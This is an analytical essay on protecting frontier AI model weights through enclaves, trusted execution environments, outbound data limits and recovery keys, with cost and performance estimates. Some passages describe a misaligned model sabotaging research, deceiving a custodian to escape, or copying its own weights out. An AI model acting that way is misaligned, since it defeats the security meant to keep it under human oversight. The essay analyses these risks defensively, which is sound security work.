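The draft puts weights in "weight enclaves", isolated sections of a network that has no connection to the outside world. Four rules would affect engineers' daily work:

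- Only tested and signed code may run in an enclave, and nobody may write code there interactively.
- Each enclave must fit in a single facility, and no network may connect it directly to another enclave.
- Hardware limits how fast data can leave. Larger transfers have to travel on encrypted physical media, such as drives that someone carries.
- Two people must authorise operations on the weights, and at least one of them must be a custodian with the highest clearance.

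The draft still lets human custodians authorise a transfer, so it isn't a no-access design. It is meant to stop thieves and spies, and a custodian employed by the developer could carry out a government order. But a no-access design would need similar limits on code and outgoing data, so the draft is a useful guide to the inconvenience one would impose.

Thiergart and colleagues have not yet chosen a speed limit for outgoing data. At 1 megabyte per second, for example, copying a trillion-parameter model's 2 TB of weights would take 23 days, and copying its 14 TB checkpoint would take 162 days.

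A limit of 1 MB/s would suit a developer that uses its model internally, but not a large public service. If each token takes four bytes, the limit allows 250,000 tokens a second. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* reports that a protected server with eight GPUs produced about 5,700 tokens a second in a test, so about 44 such servers would reach the limit. A service 100 times larger would need 100 MB/s, which would let someone copy the 2 TB of weights in under six hours. Splitting the service among 100 enclaves with 1 MB/s each wouldn't help much, because an attacker who reached all of them could take a different hundredth of the weights from each.

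The draft avoids this problem by prohibiting outside connections, so it doesn't cover a public chatbot. For internal use, it suggests saving bandwidth by removing the model's intermediate reasoning from each answer before the answer leaves the enclave.

Some of the inconvenience would begin years earlier, during construction. The draft calls for shielded rooms without wireless devices. Only people with the highest clearance could enter unescorted, and they would have to go in pairs. Developers would also have to agree on security features with chip manufacturers before those manufacturers finished their designs. A developer worried only about government orders could skip the radio shielding, but would still have to physically protect the chips from its own staff.

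### What memory protection costs in speed

In a no-access design that relies on TEEs, encryption also slows the movement of data between protected areas. The chips themselves calculate at almost full speed in protected mode. Yin and Wang (2026) measured 99.8 per cent of normal speed for a large matrix multiplication on NVIDIA's B300 GPU in *The Serialized Bridge*.

According to the Blackwell benchmark, protection adds about 12 microseconds each time the server's main processor sends a GPU a piece of work. A serving program that sends 185 pieces for each step of its output therefore takes just over 2 milliseconds longer per step. In one test, this lengthened the step from 4.5 to 6.8 milliseconds. Engineers can avoid most of the delay by combining many pieces of work into one submission.

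The links between GPUs are harder to speed up. Encryption reduced their bandwidth by roughly 10 to 18 per cent in the same benchmark. Training uses these links heavily because the GPUs have to combine their results at every step.

Two other sets of measurements help show the range. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports the company's own serving tests from 2026. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies training on several GPUs. NVIDIA had not yet released the software to do this in protected mode, so the researchers emulated the encryption.

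| Source | Work | Effect of protection |
|---|---|---|
| Blackwell benchmark, four or eight B200 GPUs | Serving with well-tuned software | 1.5–3% less output (measured) |
| Blackwell benchmark, one B200 | Serving with untuned software | 34–39% less output (measured) |
| NVIDIA, B300 | Serving a model with 397 billion parameters | 1–7.5% less output (measured) |
| Yin and Wang, B300 | Serving several models | 1–28% less output (measured) |
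| Blackwell benchmark, eight B200s | Training with 16-bit numbers | Steps take 10–13% longer (measured) |
| Blackwell benchmark, eight B200s | Training with 8-bit numbers | Steps take 24% longer (measured) |
| Lee and colleagues, four GPUs | Training | Steps take 8.7 times as long on average (emulated) |

The serving results differ mainly because of software. Yin and Wang found that a default setting in vLLM, a widely used serving program, speeds up an unprotected GPU but slows down a protected one. Changing that setting recovered 57 per cent of the lost speed in one test. Most of their figures come from single runs, so the large differences are more reliable than the small ones. NVIDIA sells the chips, and the teams behind the other two serving studies also work for companies in this field, so independent tests would be useful.

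Faster chips may make the relative loss worse. Yin and Wang measured a loss of about 10 per cent on a slower Blackwell GPU and about 26 per cent on the B300, using the same software and workload. The B300 did the calculations faster, but data moved no faster along the encrypted path between the processor and the GPU.

Lee and colleagues found a much larger slowdown when the links had no built-in encryption. In their emulation, the GPUs encrypted and decrypted results as they passed them around a ring. With *n* GPUs, each exchange required 4(*n* − 1) of these operations, or 12 for four GPUs and 28 for eight. The largest model took 41.6 times as long to train on four GPUs. Sending fewer, larger batches of results reduced this to about three times. The B200 has encryption built into its links, so its 10 to 13 per cent slowdown is a better guide for new NVIDIA hardware.

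None of these studies measured training across several servers, which a frontier run needs. In protected mode, a B200 can't exchange data directly with the network card, so the data has to pass through the main processors of both servers. Lee and colleagues expect encryption there to become the main bottleneck. The slowdown for a run on tens of thousands of GPUs is therefore unknown and could well exceed 13 per cent. NVIDIA's next generation, Rubin, may help because it extends encryption across a rack of 72 GPUs, according to VentureBeat.

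### The burden for three kinds of model

The same rules would cause very different amounts of trouble depending on what the developer does with the model.

| | Restoring | Debugging | Moving to new hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished model, only served | Low (loading times measured) | Low to moderate (extra time unknown) | Moderate, because few chips qualify (price unknown) |
| Model in training | Low after a machine fails, moderate after losing a site (estimated) | High if each change has to wait for approval (estimated) | Moderate (transfer time estimated, speed on many servers unknown) |
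| Model under research | Low for the latest version, possibly severe for old checkpoints (unknown) | High, because researchers keep writing new programs (estimated) | Unknown |

### A finished model

Restoring a finished model is fairly easy because its weights don't change. The developer can keep encrypted copies at several sites, and each group of running servers holds another complete copy.

Loading the model can be slow because all the weights must pass through an encrypted path into the GPUs. With standard software, Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load a model with about 120 billion parameters onto one protected GPU. They reduced this to 8.4 seconds with a loader that prepares several encrypted channels in advance and uses them at once. At the same speeds, a GPU loading a 200 GB share of a larger model would need 15 minutes with the standard software and under half a minute with the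 new loader. NVIDIA also offers a blueprint, built partly from open-source software, for servers that receive a model's key only after attestation, so a developer wouldn't have to design such a system from scratch.

Finding out why a server is slow takes more effort in protected mode, which disables the GPU's detailed profiling and timing tools because they might leak data. Engineers running the Blackwell benchmark had to turn on debug mode to trace individual submissions. One of their early tests showed a 16 per cent slowdown for a workload when the true figure was 2 per cent, because earlier jobs had left the GPU in a bad state. They learned to restart the machine before every measurement.

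Faults in the answers should be easier to investigate. The developer can still log requests, subject to its privacy rules, and compare the outputs of different machines. Those methods would have helped with all three of Anthropic's 2025 bugs.

Migration could be the most burdensome part for a finished model, because Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips didn't have TEEs of their own in early 2026. Developers have been moving towards a wider mix of chips. In October 2025, for example, OpenAI announced deals with Broadcom and AMD to supplement its NVIDIA chips (elsiejang1). According to the same survey, weights are only as secure as the least secure chip or data centre that runs them.

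A developer with a no-access design would have to keep the model off unsuitable chips, and the price of doing so would depend on private contracts. If it spent $1 billion a year on serving the model and suitable chips cost 10 per cent more for the same work, it would pay an extra $100 million a year, far more than the slowdown from well-tuned protection would cost.

### A model in training

A training run has to restart several times a day, but the key service can handle these restarts automatically. Losing a whole site is harder to prepare for under the SL5 draft's rules. Copying each 14 TB checkpoint to a second site on Meta's schedule of one every 33 minutes would require about 7 GB per second, or 7,000 times the illustrative limit.

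The developer would have to send backups on physical drives. With one delivery a day, a fire could destroy a day of training plus any progress still in transit. On a cluster of 32,000 chips at $2 per chip-hour, each lost day would cost about $1.5 million. Thiergart and colleagues list availability among their objectives, but their first draft has no rules on backups. They plan to base the full version on federal standards that include them.

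The single-facility rule is a bigger sacrifice. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that it may prevent a developer from spreading a training run over several data centres or buildings, as Google and Meta do. They speculate that sites doing reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks, could instead exchange their gradients once a day on physical media. If a step took 20 seconds, each site would complete 4,320 steps between exchanges. It is unknown whether a frontier model would still learn well with such infrequent exchanges.

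This sacrifice is needed more to keep out spies than to remove the developer's access. The draft restricts long-distance links because the most capable states might break them. A developer that wanted only to be unable to obey an order could let TEEs at two sites exchange encrypted data over a network, provided no employee could obtain the keys.

Debugging would be a burden under either aim, because somebody has to approve each change to the training program. At ByteDance's rate of 31 changes in one month, the run would lose 124 hours, or 17 per cent of a 30-day month, if the cluster stopped for four hours each time while reviewers tested and signed the new version. For planned changes, the cluster could keep training on the old version during the review and lose almost no time. It would lose the full four hours only when a bug had stopped the run or was damaging the model.

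Moving an unfinished model to new machines would be less trouble than the outgoing limit suggests, because a courier could carry it on drives. Delivering a 14 TB checkpoint this way might take six hours, while sending it under the illustrative limit would take 162 days. The developer would still need custodians at both ends, or an automatic system that lets only attested machines decrypt the drives.

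### A model under research

Interpretability research, which studies a model's inner workings, would suffer most. The SL5 draft allows it inside enclaves, but a researcher there couldn't look at a result and immediately run a new command, because each new program would need to be tested and signed first.

Suppose 50 researchers each write or change 10 programs a day, and each program takes half an hour to review. Reviewing them would take 250 hours a day, or about 31 full-time reviewers. Researchers would also lose momentum while waiting, which may cost more than the reviewers' salaries. AI models could do much of the reviewing, but the draft lists research sabotage by misaligned models as a threat, so people would still have to check the riskiest programs.

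The developer could reduce the number of reviews by giving researchers general-purpose tools that they control through a few settings. But a tool flexible enough for research may, like a diagnostic program, also be flexible enough to extract the weights.

A strict limit on output would help. Researchers often train a probe, a small program that looks for a pattern in a model's activations, such as signs of deception. If they trained it inside the enclave and released one four-byte score for each of 10 million requests a day, only 40 MB a day would leave. At that rate, even a probe designed to steal the weights would need about 137 years to send 2 TB. But researchers exploring something unfamiliar often don't know which pattern to look for until they have seen the activations.

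Much AI research doesn't need the most sensitive weights. Under the draft, people and AI models can try new ideas quickly elsewhere on the isolated network, running riskier code in confined environments. Researchers can also develop interpretability methods on openly published models, but they would still have to test those methods on the strongest model, since it may behave in ways that weaker models don't. The total burden depends heavily on the share of research that needs direct access to that model's weights, and that share is unknown.

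Old checkpoints matter more to researchers than to most other users. If a model misbehaves, researchers may want to find out when in training the behaviour appeared. If the checkpoints were lost, retraining might not recover that evidence, because a new run could produce an equally capable model that never behaves the same way.

### The price of an unrecoverable key

A developer without a recovery key risks having to train its model again. The computing cost is simple to estimate, but every input here is an assumption.

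| Input | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Calculations needed to repeat training | 10²⁶ operations |
| Useful speed of one chip | 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second |
| Price of one chip for an hour | $2 |
| Chance of losing the key in a year | 0.5% |

Repeating the run would take

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds,

or about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 each, they would cost about $140 million. A 0.5 per cent chance of paying that bill costs an average of $0.7 million a year.

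The assumed chip speed is fairly conservative. In the Blackwell benchmark, protected B200s reached 5.5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second while training a dense model with 16-bit numbers. At that speed, the bill would fall to about $100 million. But the test used a single server, and large clusters lose more time to communication and failures.

The chance of loss is the least certain input. It might be much lower for a developer with well-separated HSMs at three sites, and higher for one that had never rehearsed a recovery. At 5 per cent a year, the average cost would be $7 million.

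Memory protection would probably cost more than going without a recovery key. If training took 10 to 13 per cent longer, the same run would cost an extra $14–18 million. But a developer that used TEEs and kept a recovery key would pay this too, so it isn't a reason to prefer one design over the other.

The estimate leaves out the value of lost time. Repeating the run on 32,000 chips would take about 90 days. If we also assume the model would have earned $10 million a day, the developer would lose $900 million in income, or an average of $4.5 million a year at a 0.5 per cent annual risk. The loss might be smaller if running servers still held the weights and could keep answering customers, or far larger if a competitor released a better model during those three months.

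The estimate also leaves out the work of repeating the later stages of training and the safety tests, and the delay to the next model while the chips are busy. One wrapping key may also protect several models, so the developer could lose them all at once. An average doesn't show how bad this would be, because a company might easily afford $5 million a year but not survive losing its only competitive model.

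### How quickly old weights become cheaper to replace

Better training methods steadily reduce the computing needed to build an equally capable model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated this reduction by placing 179 models on a single capability scale, using their scores on 38 tests. They assumed that a model's capability *C* depends on its training compute *F* as

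*C* = *k* × log(*F*) + *b*.

Here *k* measures how much extra compute helps, and *b* measures the quality of the training methods. The estimate of *k*, based on three families of Meta's Llama models, is 0.168. *b* rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models. The compute needed to reach a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

The estimate is very uncertain. The central figure ranges from 4 to 20 depending on the model family used for *k*, and the full range runs from 1 (no improvement) to 50. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 estimate of a two- to sixfold improvement a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives 3.2, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.5 to 6.8, based on falling prices for running openly published models.

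| Yearly efficiency gain (assumed) | Replacement cost today | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | $140 million | $70 million | $35 million |
| 3.2-fold | $140 million | $44 million | $14 million |
| Sixfold | $140 million | $23 million | $4 million |

With the sixfold gain and a 0.5 per cent risk, the average yearly cost for a two-year-old model would be only about $20,000 in compute. These figures assume that chip prices stay constant and that the developer still has its training data and code. A disaster that also destroyed the data and code would cost much more.

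The gain may also depend on the size of the run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* attributes most of a 6,930-fold improvement between 2012 and 2023 to changes whose benefit grows with scale. Without them, the improvement was about 2.6-fold. A frontier developer works at large scale, so it should get most of the benefit.

As an old model becomes cheaper to replace, its recovery key becomes less valuable, and the developer could sensibly destroy the key after a year or two. The old weights also become less attractive to a thief, who could train an equivalent model for less. But the replacement would match only the old model's general ability. Customers who relied on the old model's exact behaviour would have to retest their products, and researchers would have lost the original.

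### Urgent repairs and outside inspection

Some losses affect safety as well as convenience. If nobody could change the approved list and a security flaw like those in Intel's TDX were found, the developer would have to either use flawed machines or shut the model down.

The developer could always stop serving a model that behaved dangerously, because shutting down a machine doesn't require reading the weights. It could also filter requests and answers outside the TEE. Changing the model's behaviour is harder, because that requires fine-tuning. If the developer blocked fine-tuning so that no government could order it to fine-tune away the safeguards, it would also lose its best way to correct the model.

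Attestation might help outside inspectors with some of their work by proving that the model they are testing is the one customers use. But RAND's proposed device would only run and fine-tune the model, so inspectors couldn't study the model's inner workings unless the designers included a function for that.

The SL5 draft would let inspectors run interpretability programs inside an enclave if the programs passed review. The review would show the developer how the inspectors planned to test its model, and a dishonest developer might prepare for the test. An independent reviewer could check the programs for leaks without showing them to the developer. Either way, inspectors couldn't copy the weights to their own laboratory, which would make it harder for a second team to repeat their work.

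### The case for partial restriction

Partial restriction can provide most of the protection against thieves and rogue employees while still allowing recovery. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* warns of both sophisticated state hackers and weaker attackers who will get increasing help from AI models. TEEs, signed code and limits on outgoing data make theft harder whether or not the developer has a recovery key. If that key is split into several parts and no employee can read it alone, an attacker who takes over one engineer's account gains little from it.

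Requiring an outsider's consent also protects against groups of corrupt employees, and it can stop the company from carrying out an order alone. It might delay the developer by perhaps a day in rare emergencies, which is minor compared with a training run that costs $140 million. With the outsider's agreement, the developer can still fix security flaws, add new chips and approve research tools that nobody foresaw when it built the system.

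Full no-access would add protection only in fairly narrow circumstances, where the government could compel the outsiders as well as the developer and wanted the weights themselves. An order to run the model on the government's behalf would work against either design. To gain this extra protection, the developer would have to depend on hardware nobody has yet built for a frontier model, and it could never correct a mistake in rules it had made permanent.

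### The case for full no-access

Leaked weights cannot be recalled, whereas a developer can recover from losing a key at a cost that falls as training methods improve. Suppose unrecoverable keys cost the developer an average of $5 million a year, including lost income, and a forced handover or theft would cost it $5 billion. Leaving aside the harm to research, full no-access would pay for itself if it reduced the yearly chance of a handover or theft by 0.1 percentage points. Both dollar figures are assumptions, and the second could be much too low if it leaves out the harm that a dangerous model without safeguards could do to other people.

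Any arrangement that depends on consent also gives people a reason to pressure whoever can consent. A government might threaten an outside key holder, or persuade an allied country to compel one. Criminals might bribe or blackmail employees. A capable AI model trying to escape might deceive a custodian, and the SL5 draft already treats models that try to copy themselves out as insider threats. If no combination of people can release the weights, none of this pressure would work. This would deter outsiders only if they believed it, so independent experts would need to inspect the design.

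However, a strict design for customer-facing servers achieves little if researchers have a second copy that staff can extract, or if a training checkpoint is still stored under a recoverable key. To reach full no-access, the developer would have to put every copy under the same rules or destroy it, and accept the heavy burden on research as well as the lighter one on serving.

A developer could adopt a no-access design in stages. It would require outsiders' consent for access during training and research, then destroy the recovery key and all the less protected copies when the research is finished. If that took a year, replacing the model would cost $23 million instead of $140 million, according to the sixfold estimate. But the model would have only the weaker protection during that year, which is probably when governments and thieves would want it most.
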